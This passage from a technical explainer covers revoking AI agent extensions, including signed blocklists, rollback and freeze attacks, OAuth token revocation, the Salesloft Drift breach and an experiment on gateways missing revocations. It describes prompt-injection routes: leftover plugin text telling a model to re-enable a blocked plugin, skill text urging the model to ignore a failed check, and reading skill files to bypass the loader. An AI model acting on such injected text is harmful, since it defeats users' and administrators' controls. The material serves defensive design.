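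Critics also worry about how vendors and the governments that regulate them might use this power. In June 2024, Mozilla withdrew several anti-censorship extensions from its catalogue in Russia at the regulator's request, then reinstated them about a week later. If Firefox had uninstalled every extension that left the catalogue, the regulator could also have had these removed from people's browsers. Chrome limits this risk by disabling only malware, but Claude Code's forced-removal setting applies to plugins delisted for any reason.

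Most vendors already have a more dangerous power than disabling installed copies, which weakens the worry about attackers. A company that sends automatic updates can run new code on its users' machines. Employers have a similar power. If an administrator marks a plugin "Required", Claude Code installs it for members who sign in with their Claude account, runs its hooks on their computers and doesn't let them disable it. Someone who stole the administrator's account could do much more harm by requiring a plugin than by blocking one. Anthropic lets only an organisation's owners change its server-managed settings, and advises limiting those roles to trusted staff.

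Several safeguards reduce the risk of mistakes and misuse by the vendor. A signature on the list lets clients reject entries that someone inserted on the network or on a download server. The signature doesn't help if the attacker has the signing key or the vendor is under pressure, so a second person should have to approve each entry. The list also needs a date or sequence number so that clients can reject an outdated copy.

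Users also need an explanation. A useful notice would name the extension and its affected versions, give the reason for the block, and state whether users should change their passwords or keys. It should also explain how the publisher can appeal.

Letting users override a block is harder to do safely in an agent client than in a browser. Claude Code's commands for enabling and disabling plugins are ordinary shell commands, which the agent can run. Instructions that a disabled plugin left in the conversation could tell the model to enable the plugin again, and nothing would stop the model if the user has allowed such commands to run without a prompt. An override should therefore require something the agent can't do, such as entering a password in a separate window. Managed settings are safer in this respect because Claude Code treats them as read-only.

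Public logs make misuse of the power to block extensions easier to detect. Mozilla publishes its reasons for blocking an extension, and Microsoft keeps a public list of extensions it has removed. GitHub stores an employer's plugin policy in a Git repository, which records each change and lets colleagues review it. A log gives the publisher evidence to appeal a wrongful block, though it can't prevent one.

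Disabling an extension is usually better than deleting it. The vendor can reverse a mistake without asking users to reinstall the extension, and an investigator can still examine the files to find out what it took.

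## Checking revocation status before an extension inherits authority

If a client downloads its blocklist once a day, a user can start a session in the morning and load a skill that the registry revoked the night before. The client can close most of this gap by checking each extension's revocation status before the extension receives any of the user's authority, and refusing to load it if the check fails.

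Researchers have studied how skills enter and improve a library more than how to withdraw them. Li surveyed 124 papers on changing skill libraries and describes the changes with ten operations, which include adding, merging and pruning skills but not revoking them.

### A complete check in seven steps

Three designs cover parts of a revocation check. *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (Shen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes SIGIL, whose loader fetches a skill's record from a registry and verifies the skill before it reaches the model. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) sets out checks that a client runs at start-up, based on software from Metere's own company. *InterSAGE* (2026), a proposed protocol for communication between agents, includes an explicit revocation check. The Update Framework, an older specification for secure software updates, supplies rules for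 detecting out-of-date information.

The sequence below combines these designs with some steps inferred from known attacks. None of the designs documents those steps for agent extensions.

1. Copy the extension to a folder that neither the agent nor the extension can change. Compute a digest of every file in the copy, and record the exact version and digest of each dependency. (SIGIL documents digests for skills. The protected copy and the dependency list are inference.)
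2. Verify the signature on the files and on the manifest, a list of what the extension needs, and confirm that the client trusts the signer. (Metere documents this.)
3. Obtain a signed statement of the extension's current revocation status. (*InterSAGE* documents a check against a revocation list or a status server. Requiring a signature on the answer is inference from certificate systems.)
4. Reject the statement if it has expired, or if it is older than one the client has already accepted. (The Update Framework documents both rules for software updates. Applying them to extensions is inference.)
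5. Look up everything a revocation entry could name, including the digest, version, publisher and signing key, for the extension and each dependency. (Inference.)
6. Issue a permission that covers only the tools and data the extension needs and that soon expires. (SIGIL documents the limits. The expiry is inference for extensions.)
7. Load the extension's text into the model's context from the protected copy. (SIGIL documents verification before loading.)

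The client stops at the first failure and does not load the extension. Metere's seven start-up checks also fail closed, but none of them fetches revocation status, so a correctly signed skill would still pass after its registry had revoked it.

*InterSAGE* verifies the distributor's signature when an agent installs a skill, but checks for revocation later, when a second agent looking for a partner examines the skills the first agent advertises. This keeps the second agent from choosing a partner with a revoked skill, but the first agent may already have been using that skill for weeks.

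SIGIL comes closer to a check at loading. Its loader requests the skill from the registry and continues only if the registry lists it as approved. This would work as a live revocation check if the registry stopped serving a skill as soon as someone proved it malicious. SIGIL's re-audit rules fine the auditors who approved such a skill, but its loading protocol has no separate revocation step. When a developer submits a fix for a vulnerable skill, the old version also stays available until the new one passes review. This keeps the service running, but users continue to load the vulnerable version.

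Dependencies are the hardest part of step 1. If a script doesn't pin a package to one version, the client could refuse the extension, or it could choose a version, check it, and make the script use it. Linked web pages are harder to handle than packages because the agent fetches them only after the check.

Step 2 would fail for most extensions today because few are signed. In Metere's design, an employer solves this by using its own key to sign the skills it accepts. A signature doesn't guarantee a skill's behaviour, so each manifest also records how thoroughly someone has verified the skill, on a four-level scale. At the lowest level, a human must approve every action that the client can't undo.

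A registry could also use these levels as a milder response than a block. If a skill turned out to have a flaw, a new manifest could return it to the lowest level, so that it kept working under closer supervision. However, Metere's client fixes the level for the whole session, so the change would not take effect until the next session.

For step 6, SIGIL compares the tools and data in the skill's manifest with those the user is authorised to use. If the skill requests more, the loader asks the user or refuses. When a task needs several skills, the loader automatically grants only the permissions that all their manifests share. Suppose one manifest lists reading files and sending email, and another lists reading files and running scripts. Both skills may read files, but the user must authorise sending email and running scripts. Otherwise the first skill's text could cause the model to run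 a script that only the second had permission to run. Shen and colleagues report that this approach mitigated 90.2 per cent of the attacks that combined skills in their tests. It also prompts the user more often, because skills that are useful together often do different things.

An expiry date limits the damage if a later revocation doesn't get through. Sharma and Shah (2026), in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, propose that any authority one agent passes to another should carry an expiry and terms for revocation, and should never exceed the first agent's own. The same rule suits extensions, although Sharma and Shah have not tested the architecture.

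### Why text must wait for the check

The client has to check a skill's revocation status before assembling the system prompt, because the prompt includes the author's description of the skill. If the client waits until the model selects the skill, that description is already in the prompt. Any supporting files the agent reads later must come from the same copy that the client checked.

Nothing in the context marks a skill's text as untrusted, and Li and colleagues cite tests in which different models reacted differently to the same attack. An attacker could write in the skill that a failed check is a known bug and that the model should read the file another way. The client, not the model, therefore has to run the check. In SIGIL, the model can choose which skill to load but can't skip verification. This guarantee holds only if the loader is the only way to bring a skill's text into the conversation.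 An agent that can also open the skill's folder with an ordinary file-reading tool can bypass the check.

The same order makes sense for an MCP server. The client should check the server's status before passing the server's tool descriptions to the model, since they can contain hostile instructions just as a skill's description can.

A client can also check one version of a file and load another. If it hashes SKILL.md, finds the file in good standing, and then reopens it to load it, a malicious program already running on the machine could replace the file in between. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error. The client can avoid it by reading the file once, then hashing and loading the same bytes. The same applies to scripts, which may not run until hours after the check.

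SIGIL normally loads the registry's copy of a skill, so there is no local file to alter. For skills that exist only on the developer's own machine, it recomputes the digest at every load. The Update Framework withholds a downloaded file from the application until all security checks are complete. Metere does not let the agent change a loaded skill during the session unless the person in charge approves, and an approved change produces a new skill that must be verified before the next session.

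### Installation, session start, loading or every call

Even if the files never change, their revocation status can. How soon the client notices depends on when it checks:

| The client checks at | What it catches | What it misses | How often it checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation | Extensions revoked before the user installs them | Every later revocation, for as long as the copy exists | Once per copy |
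| Session start | Revocations since the last session, before any description reaches the model | Revocations during the session | Once per session |
| Loading | Revocations up to the moment the model selects the skill | Instructions in a description already in the context; revocations after loading | Once per skill loaded |
| Each tool call | Revocations during the session, before the next action | Scripts already running; text already in the context | Possibly hundreds of times per session |

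Checking only at installation is inadequate, because an attacker can publish a harmless skill and change it later. The first check should happen no later than session start, because that is when extensions' descriptions enter the context. But agents may work for hours, and a check at session start would miss any revocation published after it.

A sensible precaution in Metere's design can delay revocation. Once the client has started, it freezes the set of loaded skills and locks its list of trusted signers, so that a hostile instruction can't add a skill or key. But the lock also prevents removals. If someone steals a publisher's signing key while the client is running, the client will trust that key until the client is restarted. A lock that blocked only additions would keep most of the protection and allow revocations.

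Checking every tool call is practical if the client uses a saved copy of the revocation status. Shen and colleagues measured average registry response times of 51.7 to 157.6 milliseconds, depending on the registry's database, while SIGIL's local verification took at most 0.495 milliseconds. A session with 500 tool calls would wait 26 to 79 seconds in total if every call queried the registry, but no more than a quarter of a second if every call used a local check. SIGIL doesn't make these checks on every call, so these totals are only a rough guide, but they suggest that the client should refresh its saved copy in the background and consult it at session start, at each load and at each call.

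A client that checks revocation status on each call may not know which extension is responsible for the call. When the model sends an email, it may be following the user's request, the instructions in one skill or a combination of several. Checking only the extension that provides the email tool would miss a revoked skill whose text prompted the message. The safer rule is to treat a revocation as affecting every call in a conversation that contains the skill's text. The client would then pause the session and let the user continue in a new one without that text. The user would lose some work, but a narrower rule would depend on the model to correctly identify what prompted each call.

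### Old status and withheld status

A valid signature shows who issued a status list, but not that it is the latest one. An attacker who controls the network or a download server can therefore supply an outdated list without forging anything.

In a rollback attack, the attacker supplies an older version of data the client has already seen. Suppose a registry numbers its revocation lists, and a malicious skill first appears in list 120. The client has downloaded list 120, but an attacker now sends it list 119, which has a valid signature and doesn't include the skill. To detect this, the client needs to remember the highest list number it has accepted and refuse any list with a lower one.

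In a freeze attack, the attacker keeps resending the newest list the client already has. If the client had only reached list 119 when the registry published list 120, the attacker could answer every update request with list 119. That list isn't older than anything the client has seen, so it passes the rollback check. The client can detect the attack only if the list has an expiry date. The Update Framework's *Security* page states that trust should expire if nobody renews it.

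The Update Framework applies this principle with a small timestamp file. An automated process signs a new one at regular intervals, even when nothing else has changed. The file contains the version number and digest of the snapshot, a second signed file that lists the current version of each metadata file describing the repository's contents. A client that can't get a current timestamp can detect that it may be missing updates, but it can't distinguish an attack from a broken connection.

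These regular signatures take a lot of work to maintain. *Why does it need to be so TUF?*, an article from Sigstore, a project for signing open-source software, calls them "by far the most controversial part of TUF" and says they address a fairly narrow threat. That view is reasonable for ordinary updates, because a user who misses one usually keeps a version that worked well the day before. The case for regular signatures is stronger with revocation, because the missing update may be the only warning that an installed extension steals passwords.

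The timestamp key has to stay online, where it is easier to steal. According to The Update Framework, its theft poses minimal risk to clients, since a thief can't use it to approve malicious files. The risk would be greater in a revocation system, where a thief could keep signing new timestamps for an old list to prolong a freeze. The list therefore needs its own expiry date and a signature from a different key, ideally one kept offline.

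A client should also keep its last list after the list expires. The client can't use an expired list to confirm that an extension is still trusted, but it can use the list's number to recognise an even older list. VMware describes a test in which a client returns after its saved timestamp has expired and must still use that timestamp to detect a rollback. Cybersecurity Help lists a flaw in a Go version of The Update Framework, where faulty rollback checks let an attacker make clients install older software.

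When an agent runs in a container, each new container may start without a record of earlier revocation lists, so an attacker could give it any list that hasn't expired. To guard against this, the administrator can store the number of the latest accepted list outside the container or include a recent list when building it.

If revocation lists are numbered, an attacker who obtains a signing key could publish one with an enormous number, and clients would then reject every genuine list as too old. The Update Framework calls this a fast-forward attack. Recovery requires a higher-ranking key that can replace the stolen one and reset the count.

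Version numbers also make it harder for a publisher to return to a safe version after a hijack. Metere's client rejects an older signed manifest once it has received a newer one. If version 7 is malicious and version 6 was sound, the publisher has to release version 6's files again as version 8.

### Two formats for status lists

Registries could publish revocation status using either of two existing standards for digital credentials. Both use one long row of bits in which each credential has a fixed position.

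*Token Status List (TSL)* (Looker, Bastian and Bormann, 2026) defines a format for publishing the status of tokens, which are signed pieces of data such as a digital identity card or an access pass. It was written for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, and the June 2026 draft has reached the last editing stage before publication. Each token contains the address of a status list and an index, its position in that list. To check a token, a program downloads the signed list, decompresses it and reads the value at that index.

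Each value takes one, two, four or eight bits. The draft defines 0 as valid, 1 as invalid and 2 as suspended, so a list that includes suspensions needs at least two bits per token. A registry could mark a skill under investigation as 2, and a moderator could later change the value to 0 or 1. At two bits each, the official MCP registry's 72,606 version records would take up about 18 kB before compression.

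As with a certificate revocation list, fetching the list reveals to the registry only the client's network address and which list it fetched. However, the registry could track users by giving every skill its own list.

In the draft, the `exp` field sets the time after which nobody should rely on a list, and the `ttl` field sets how long a client should wait before looking for a new one. One of the draft's sample lists has a `ttl` of 12 hours but an `exp` about 19 years after the date of issue. The sample only illustrates the format, but if a registry copied those values, an attacker could freeze a client on the same list for years unless the client set its own maximum age. The draft lets clients set such a limit but doesn't require one. Its validation steps also don't include comparing a new list with the last one accepted, so an agent client would have to add the rollback check itself.

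The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published the other format, Bitstring Status List, as a standard in 2025. It works with W3C verifiable credentials, which are signed statements about a person or thing. Each credential's status entry has a stated purpose, such as revocation, which is permanent, or suspension, which the issuer can reverse. *InterSAGE* already describes each skill with a signed statement based on the W3C's credential format, so Bitstring Status List would be the natural choice there. The first format would be easier to adopt in a system built on ordinary access tokens.

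Neither format can cover a skill that has no index. Someone who copies a SKILL.md folder into another repository can leave out the signed statement, and then the client has nothing to look up. The client could refuse any skill without a signed statement, but that would block most skills in use today. A registry would therefore also need to publish a list of revoked digests.

The formats also record one status per token, while a revocation may concern a publisher or a signing key. A registry could issue a separate statement for each publisher and key, each with its own index. The client would then look up several positions for each skill and refuse the skill if the status at any position was invalid.

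### A worked example of the exposure window

The exposure window runs from the discovery of a compromise until the extension can no longer have any effect. In an example with invented but plausible numbers, someone reports a malicious skill at midnight. The registry takes 6 hours to confirm the report and 10 minutes to publish the revocation. Clients fetch new status every hour, a session can last 8 hours, and any access token the skill obtains is valid for 1 hour.

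The registry publishes the revocation at 06:10. In the worst case, a client fetched the old status a moment earlier and won't fetch again until 07:10. Just before then, a user starts a session and loads the skill. If the client checks only at loading, the skill can keep working until the session ends at 15:10. It may obtain a new token at the last moment, and that token works until 16:10. The longest possible exposure is

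6 h + 10 min + 1 h + 8 h + 1 h = 16 h 10 min

If the client checks every call against the same saved status, it blocks the skill's next call after 07:10. The session and the token no longer add anything, and the total is

6 h + 10 min + 1 h = 7 h 10 min

The table shows how much each delay matters.

| Change to the example | Check at loading only | Check on every call |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 h 10 min | 7 h 10 min |
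| Clients fetch status every 5 minutes | 15 h 15 min | 6 h 15 min |
| Sessions last at most 1 hour | 9 h 10 min | 7 h 10 min |
| Registry publishes a temporary hold 30 minutes after the report, not 6 hours | 10 h 40 min | 1 h 40 min |
| Both the hold and the 5-minute fetches | 9 h 45 min | 45 min |

If the client checks revocation status only when it loads an extension, the delay in withdrawing authority depends mostly on session length. If it checks on every call, most of the remaining delay comes from confirming the report. Fetching status more often then saves less than an hour, while an early hold saves five and a half hours. This is a strong reason for registries to use temporary holds while they investigate.

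The figure of 7 hours 10 minutes also assumes that everything the skill does passes through a call the client checks, and that the check uses up-to-date revocation status. A script that is already running can continue without a new call. If the skill has sent a token to the attacker, the attacker can use it directly until it expires, which can extend the window to 8 hours 10 minutes.

The windows in the table exclude the time before anyone notices the attack. The malicious skills on skills.sh were available for 22 days, so even the longest window would have added less than 5 per cent to the total. Faster revocation is still worthwhile because the number of users affected can grow quickly once a skill becomes popular.

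### What to do when status is unavailable

A client sometimes cannot get the current revocation status. The Update Framework detects this failure but leaves the response to the application. Looker and colleagues say that a program "should" reject a token if any status check fails, a word that in internet standards allows exceptions for good reasons.

A status service that is available 99.9 per cent of the time is down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month (0.001 × 43,200 minutes). If clients queried it directly on every call and failed closed, every extension that depended on it would stop during that time. If a user's extensions came from five sources, each with its own equally reliable status service, at least one service would be down for about 3.6 hours a month, assuming independent outages.

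Refusing one extension because its status can't be checked leaves the rest working, but a status server failure could stop many at once. An engineer might need a skill to repair a cloud service during an outage, but be unable to use it because the status server runs on the same service. An attacker could also overload the status server, as some browser makers feared.

Failing open is riskier for an agent than for a browser. A certificate thief needs to control the network to block a browser's revocation check, but a malicious extension may already be running on the user's computer, where it could delete the saved status list or block connections to the registry. If the client then failed open, the extension could avoid revocation. The client should keep its status list and its checking program where extensions can't write, for example under a separate system account.

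A grace period offers a compromise. Suppose a client fetches status every hour but accepts a saved copy for up to 4 hours after the registry signed it. When an outage begins, the copy is at most about an hour old, so the client can continue for roughly 3 more hours, and a 43-minute failure would not interrupt it. However, an attacker who blocks updates can use the whole grace period. In the worked example, that would add 3 hours to the window, making it 10 hours 10 minutes with a check on every call and 19 hours 10 minutes with a check only at loading.

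The grace period can vary by action. Metere separates actions that the client can reverse by itself, such as an edit it holds in memory before saving, from those it can't, such as sending an email or making a payment. A client could let an extension continue reversible work based on an older revocation status but require current status for anything irreversible.

That distinction needs one adjustment for malicious extensions. Reading a file changes nothing, so there is nothing to reverse, but an extension that reads a file of cloud keys may already have what it came for. Access to credentials and private data should come under the strict rule as well. One possible policy looks like this:

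| Age of the saved status | Install or load an extension | Reversible work | Irreversible actions and access to credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 hour | Allow | Allow | Allow within the extension's permissions |
| 1 to 4 hours | Refuse new installations; load existing extensions | Allow | Ask a human |
| Over 4 hours | Refuse | Pause the extension | Refuse, except through an emergency override |

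The time limits are inferences about design and would vary between organisations. A bank might remove the grace period for payments, while a researcher working on a train might accept day-old revocation status for a skill that formats references.

Human approval works only if the agent can't supply it itself. *xChk* (MacGuire, 2026) describes an identity service in which an agent must wait to take a high-risk action until a person approves it with a passkey, a login credential stored on the person's own device. The agent then receives a short-lived grant and retries the action. MacGuire developed the service and is the only source for how it works in practice. The same arrangement would suit the emergency override, with a grant that covers one extension and one task, and a record of who approved it.

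An expired revocation list is weaker evidence that an extension is still trusted, but its revocations should still apply. Whatever the grace period, if the list marks a skill as revoked, the client should keep blocking that skill until a newer signed list reverses the revocation.

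## Withdrawing permissions from a running extension

A client can refuse to load a revoked skill, but it can't take back an access token that the skill's script has already copied. Whoever holds the token can still use it with a cloud or email service, because the service doesn't check the client's list of revoked extensions. Someone has to revoke the token at the service, or arrange in advance that the extension never holds the real one.

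### Revoking a token at its source

Many online services grant access through OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets a user connect a program to an account without giving it the password. When the user approves the connection, the service's authorisation server typically issues an access token and a longer-lived refresh token. The program sends the access token with each request for data. When the access token expires, often within hours, the program uses the refresh token to get a new one. An extension that keeps its refresh token can therefore keep working long after its first access token expires.

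*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines how a program gives up its tokens. The program sends the token and its own credentials to the authorisation server, which checks that it issued the token to that program before invalidating it. The standard requires servers to support revoking refresh tokens but only recommends that they support revoking access tokens. A server that supports both should also revoke the associated access tokens whenever it revokes a refresh token. If someone revokes only the access token, the server may leave the refresh token valid, and the extension can use it to get a new access token moments later.

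This procedure works for an honest program that cleans up when the user uninstalls it. A malicious extension won't ask the server to revoke its tokens, and an employer or registry can't ask for it, because only the program that a token belongs to can make the request. Lodderstedt and colleagues note that the standard is not generally intended as a defence against token theft. After an attack, the user can withdraw the approval at the service, or the service can invalidate the tokens.

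The server's reply is also weak evidence that anything has changed, because the server returns the same success code whether it has just revoked the token or the token was already invalid. An administrator who submits an old token will therefore see a success code even if the extension is using a newer one.

How quickly revocation takes effect depends on the kind of access token. Some tokens are handles whose permissions the service looks up at the authorisation server on every use, so a revoked handle fails at the next lookup. Others contain their own permissions and expiry date, which the service can verify without contacting the authorisation server. The service will keep accepting a self-contained token until it expires, unless the authorisation server has a separate way to notify the service of the revocation.

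### Live lookups and leases

Two years later, *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) standardised these lookups. A service sends a token to the authorisation server and learns whether it is active, which usually means that it has not expired or been revoked and is valid for that service. The service must authenticate first, so that an attacker can't use the lookup to test guessed tokens.

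Looking up the token on every request is slow, so a service may save the answer. If it keeps answers for five minutes and someone revokes the token just after a lookup, the token works for almost five more minutes. Richer lets the system's designers choose how long services keep answers, but forbids keeping them past the token's stated expiry. A service that handles very sensitive data can choose not to save answers. Even then, a large export that passed the check before the revocation may still finish.

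A lease is a permission that ends unless its holder renews it. Short-lived access tokens work as leases if the authorisation server checks the extension's revocation status at each renewal. The server revokes the permission by refusing the next renewal. The service that accepts the token needs only a reasonably accurate clock, and an attacker can't prolong the lease by blocking messages. With ten-minute leases, a revoked extension loses access within ten minutes.

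Short leases make extensions dependent on the authorisation server. An extension with ten-minute leases renews them 48 times in an eight-hour session, and if the server is down for longer than ten minutes, every extension that relies on it stops. Leases also don't make API keys expire, and many services issue those keys without an expiry date.

### Pushing revocations to other services

A service that relies on leases or lookups learns of a revocation only when the lease expires or the service next checks. The Shared Signals Framework lets one organisation notify another as soon as something changes. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (CAEP; Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines the messages. One of them, `session-revoked`, identifies a session that has ended and can include when and why it ended, and whether an administrator, a user or an automatic policy ended it. The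 sender can also describe the session by a combination of user, device and customer organisation, and the message then covers every matching session.

The sending and receiving organisations must set up pushed revocation messages in advance and agree on how to identify the same session. The receiver must also act on each message. The revoked authority then lasts only until the message is delivered and processed. If a message is lost, the authority can last until the token expires, so pushed messages work best with short leases.

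The OpenID Foundation (2025) announced the final versions of the framework and CAEP in September 2025. The OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) sets minimum features for products that exchange these messages, but a product doesn't have to support every use the profile describes. An employer therefore needs to check that a given service acts on `session-revoked`.

These messages are also too broad for many extensions. If an extension uses its user's own session, ending that session also signs the user out. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes an even broader request, which would let a security tool or outside identity provider ask a service to revoke all of a user's tokens. That would cut off a malicious extension along with every legitimate program the user had connected to the service. The proposal is a draft from February 2026 and is set to expire on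 29 August.

### Giving the extension a handle that can be cut

Operating-system researchers faced a similar problem in the 1970s. In a capability system, a program can use a file or device only if it holds a capability, an unforgeable reference that identifies the object and permits its use. Programs can copy capabilities to one another, which makes sharing easy but leaves the owner unable to find all the copies. Redell (1974), in *Naming and Protection in Extendable Operating Systems*, examined this conflict between free sharing and revocation.

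The usual solution, which goes back to Redell, is a revocable forwarder. The owner keeps the real capability inside an intermediate object and hands out references only to that object. For an agent, a gateway, meaning a checkpoint between the agent and outside services, can do the same job. Take the earlier skill that draws charts from figures in cloud storage:

1. The gateway stores the real cloud token where the skill's script can't read it.
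2. It creates a random handle and records that this handle permits reading one folder.
3. The script sends its requests to the gateway with the handle. The gateway checks each request, adds the real token and passes it on to the cloud service.
4. To revoke the permission, an administrator deletes the record. From then on, every copy of the handle fails, including any that the script sent to an attacker.

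Revocation doesn't involve the cloud service, so a forwarder also works with services that revoke tokens slowly or not at all. Deleting the record stops the next request, but a request that the gateway has already passed on may finish.

The method fails if the script can get round the gateway, for example by finding the real token in an environment variable. It can also fail if a reply gives the script new authority. For example, cloud storage services can issue download links that work for anyone until they expire, so a script that obtains one can download the file without its handle. A stricter gateway replaces these links with its own handles. Each extension also needs a separate handle, because revoking a shared one would cut off every extension that uses it.

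| Method | Who must cooperate | How long revoked authority can last |
|---|---|---|
| Token revocation | The service that issued the token | Until the next lookup for a handle; until expiry for a self-contained token |
| Introspection | The authorisation server and the service that accepts the token | Until the saved answer expires |
| Lease | The authorisation server, which refuses renewal, and the service, which checks the expiry date | The rest of the lease |
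| Pushed message | Sender and receiver, by prior arrangement | Delivery and processing time; until expiry if the message is lost |
| Revocable forwarder | Whoever runs the forwarder | Until the next request |

### Extensions that share the agent's process

All these methods work best when an extension has its own token, session or handle, which skills often lack. When the model follows a skill's instructions, the client acts with its own permissions, so the service receives only the client's usual token.

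A skill's script runs as a separate process, but usually under the agent's user account and with a copy of the agent's environment variables. Killing that process doesn't stop other programs it has started. Changing a file's permissions may not help either. Unix-like systems check them when a program opens the file, so a script that already has it open can keep reading it.

If the agent and the extension share a token, revoking it cuts off both. The agent usually has to restart to receive a new one, since other programs generally can't change the environment variables of a running process. An administrator should stop the agent and any processes the extension started, revoke the shared tokens, remove the extension, and only then issue new tokens and start a new session. If the extension is still running when the new tokens are issued, it can read those too.

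Running each extension's code under a separate system account, with its own handle, avoids most of this disruption. An administrator could then stop one script and revoke its handle while the agent kept running. The user would still need to start a new conversation to remove the skill's text.

### The Salesloft Drift breach

An attack in August 2025 shows what bulk revocation can achieve when an integration has its own tokens. Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Its owner, Salesloft, held OAuth tokens that let Drift use those companies' accounts at other services, including Salesforce, where many keep sales and support records. An attacker stole these tokens from Drift's cloud environment. Like a remote MCP server, Drift ran on its operator's machines, so the companies could not cut off the attacker by deleting a local copy.

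*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives Google's account of the attack. Salesloft's notices are in Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, and two affected customers, Cloudflare (2025) and Workday, published statements.

| Date in 2025 | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| March to June | Attacker has access to Salesloft's account on GitHub | Clari/Salesloft |
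| 8 to 18 August | Attacker uses stolen tokens to export data from customers' Salesforce accounts | Larsen and colleagues |
| 9 August | Attacker reads email in a few Google Workspace accounts with tokens for another product, Drift Email | Larsen and colleagues |
| 17 August | Attacker exports the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes | Cloudflare |
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke all active access and refresh tokens for Drift's Salesforce connection | Larsen and colleagues |
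| 23 August | Cloudflare and Workday learn of the problem | Cloudflare, Workday |
| 25 August | Cloudflare disables Drift's user account and revokes its client ID and secrets | Cloudflare |
| 28 August | Google revokes the Drift Email tokens and disables the connection | Larsen and colleagues |
| 5 September | Salesloft takes Drift offline | Clari/Salesloft |
| 16 September | Drift returns, with some connections still disabled | Clari/Salesloft |

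The revocation on 20 August protected every customer's Salesforce account at once, without each company having to act. Google's investigators told The Hacker News that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected (*Salesloft OAuth Breach via Drift AI*, 2025). But the last theft that Google dates was two days before the revocation, so the attacker may already have had everything they wanted.

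The revocation was also too narrow. Salesloft initially told customers who didn't connect Drift to Salesforce that they were unaffected. Google then found that the attacker had also stolen Drift Email tokens, and revoked them 19 days after the attacker used them. Google advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as compromised. After a breach of the platform that holds the tokens, that is a safer starting point than revoking only the tokens the attacker is known to have used.

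In its first notice, Salesloft asked administrators to reconnect Drift to Salesforce immediately, which meant giving new tokens to a platform that nobody had yet confirmed was secure. Investigators later dated the intrusion to between 22 March and 5 September. None of the statements reports that the attacker stole the replacement tokens, but it would have been safer to leave the connection off until investigators had secured Drift.

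Salesloft could not revoke the API keys that customers had used to connect Drift to other services, so customers had to do it themselves, one service at a time. Revoking Drift's tokens also did not disable other secrets in the stolen data. Cloudflare searched its support cases, found 104 of its own API tokens that customers may have pasted in while asking for help, and replaced them all.

Kolhe (2026), who works for the identity software vendor Okta, argues in *AI Security* that organisations lacked a standard protocol for telling each other that Drift's tokens had been revoked. CAEP, a standard for sharing such news, had been final for about six months when the article appeared in March 2026, so the remaining problem is mostly that organisations haven't adopted it. A faster message could have alerted Cloudflare up to three days earlier, but its data had already been stolen by 20 August,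 so earlier detection would have helped much more.

### Why receipt doesn't prove enforcement

When Salesloft announced that it had revoked the tokens, it was reporting an action at the source. In a company that runs many gateways, each may keep its own saved copy of what an agent is allowed to do, and a revocation has to change every copy. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, break this process into six stages:

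| Stage | What has happened | Who can confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer has recorded the revocation | Issuer |
| C1 | The sender has saved a signed notice in its queue | Sender |
| C2 | The receiver has acknowledged the notice | Sender |
| C3 | The receiver has verified and stored the notice | Receiver |
| C4 | Every gateway has installed the block and returned a receipt | Gateways |
| C5 | No forbidden action has taken effect through any gateway during a set period | An independent check of the affected files and databases |

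Let *G* be the set of gateways that might accept the permission, and *W* the period of observation. A revocation is complete if

C0 holds, and C4(*g*) and C5(*g*, *W*) hold for every gateway *g* in *G*

The verdict covers only the listed gateways and calls during the chosen period. It doesn't rule out calls through a gateway missing from the list or calls made after the period ended.

Liu, Yu and Zhang show that records from C0 to C3 can't establish that a revocation is complete. They compare two cases in which the issuer, sender and receiver have identical records. In one, every gateway gets the notice and blocks the agent. In the other, the receiver stores the notice but can't pass it to one gateway, which lets a call through. A program that has only the records up to C3 must give the same verdict in both cases, so it either wrongly declares the second revocation complete or fails to confirm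 the first.

If each gateway is guaranteed to drop its saved permission after, say, 60 seconds unless the issuer renews it, the issuer can stop renewing, wait 60 seconds, and know that the permission has gone, provided the clocks are accurate. Without such a guarantee, someone has to collect evidence from the gateways that they have dropped the permission.

### The 16-host experiment

Liu, Yu and Zhang tested the gap on 16 Amazon cloud machines, eight of which were gateways. Keycloak, an open-source identity server, sent signed CAEP `session-revoked` messages to two receivers. Each receiver had to pass them to four gateways.

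The test used 225 calls based on ones an agent had made in earlier benchmark runs. The researchers hadn't kept the original contents, so they gave each call a simple effect they could undo. Of these calls, 112 created a file and 113 added a row to a database. The researchers counted the effects by checking the files and database directly rather than relying on the gateways' replies.

To create the fault, the researchers added a firewall rule that stopped one receiver from passing revocations to its gateways. Keycloak could still reach the receiver, and agents' calls could still reach the gateways. Each of 30 test blocks included a normal revocation, a revocation with the fault, and a recovery after they removed the rule.

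In normal delivery and after recovery, the gateways denied all 225 calls. With the fault, the receiver acknowledged and stored the revocation in every block, but its four gateways had no record of it and allowed all 112 calls assigned to them. These calls, 49.78 per cent of the total, all took effect. A second run on newly created machines gave the same numbers.

The researchers chose the fault and assigned calls to gateways beforehand, so the percentage doesn't measure how often this happens in practice. A different assignment would have changed it. The experiment shows that a receiver can hold a valid revocation while gateways under it continue to carry out real actions. The narrow setup used one cloud region, an experimental Keycloak feature, and gateways and receivers that the researchers wrote themselves. They also got the same kind of failure on a single machine with separately developed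 software for making access decisions.

Adding a second way to fetch messages might not fix the fault, because once a receiver acknowledges a pushed message, Keycloak treats it as delivered and stops holding it for collection. A repair has to start from the missing gateway receipts or use a separate log that gateways can read.

### The live-agent test

The 16-host experiment used calls fixed in advance. Liu, Yu and Zhang also ran a live agent, taken from the MCPMark benchmark, that could read each result and choose its next step. The agent used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, on ten tasks involving files or databases.

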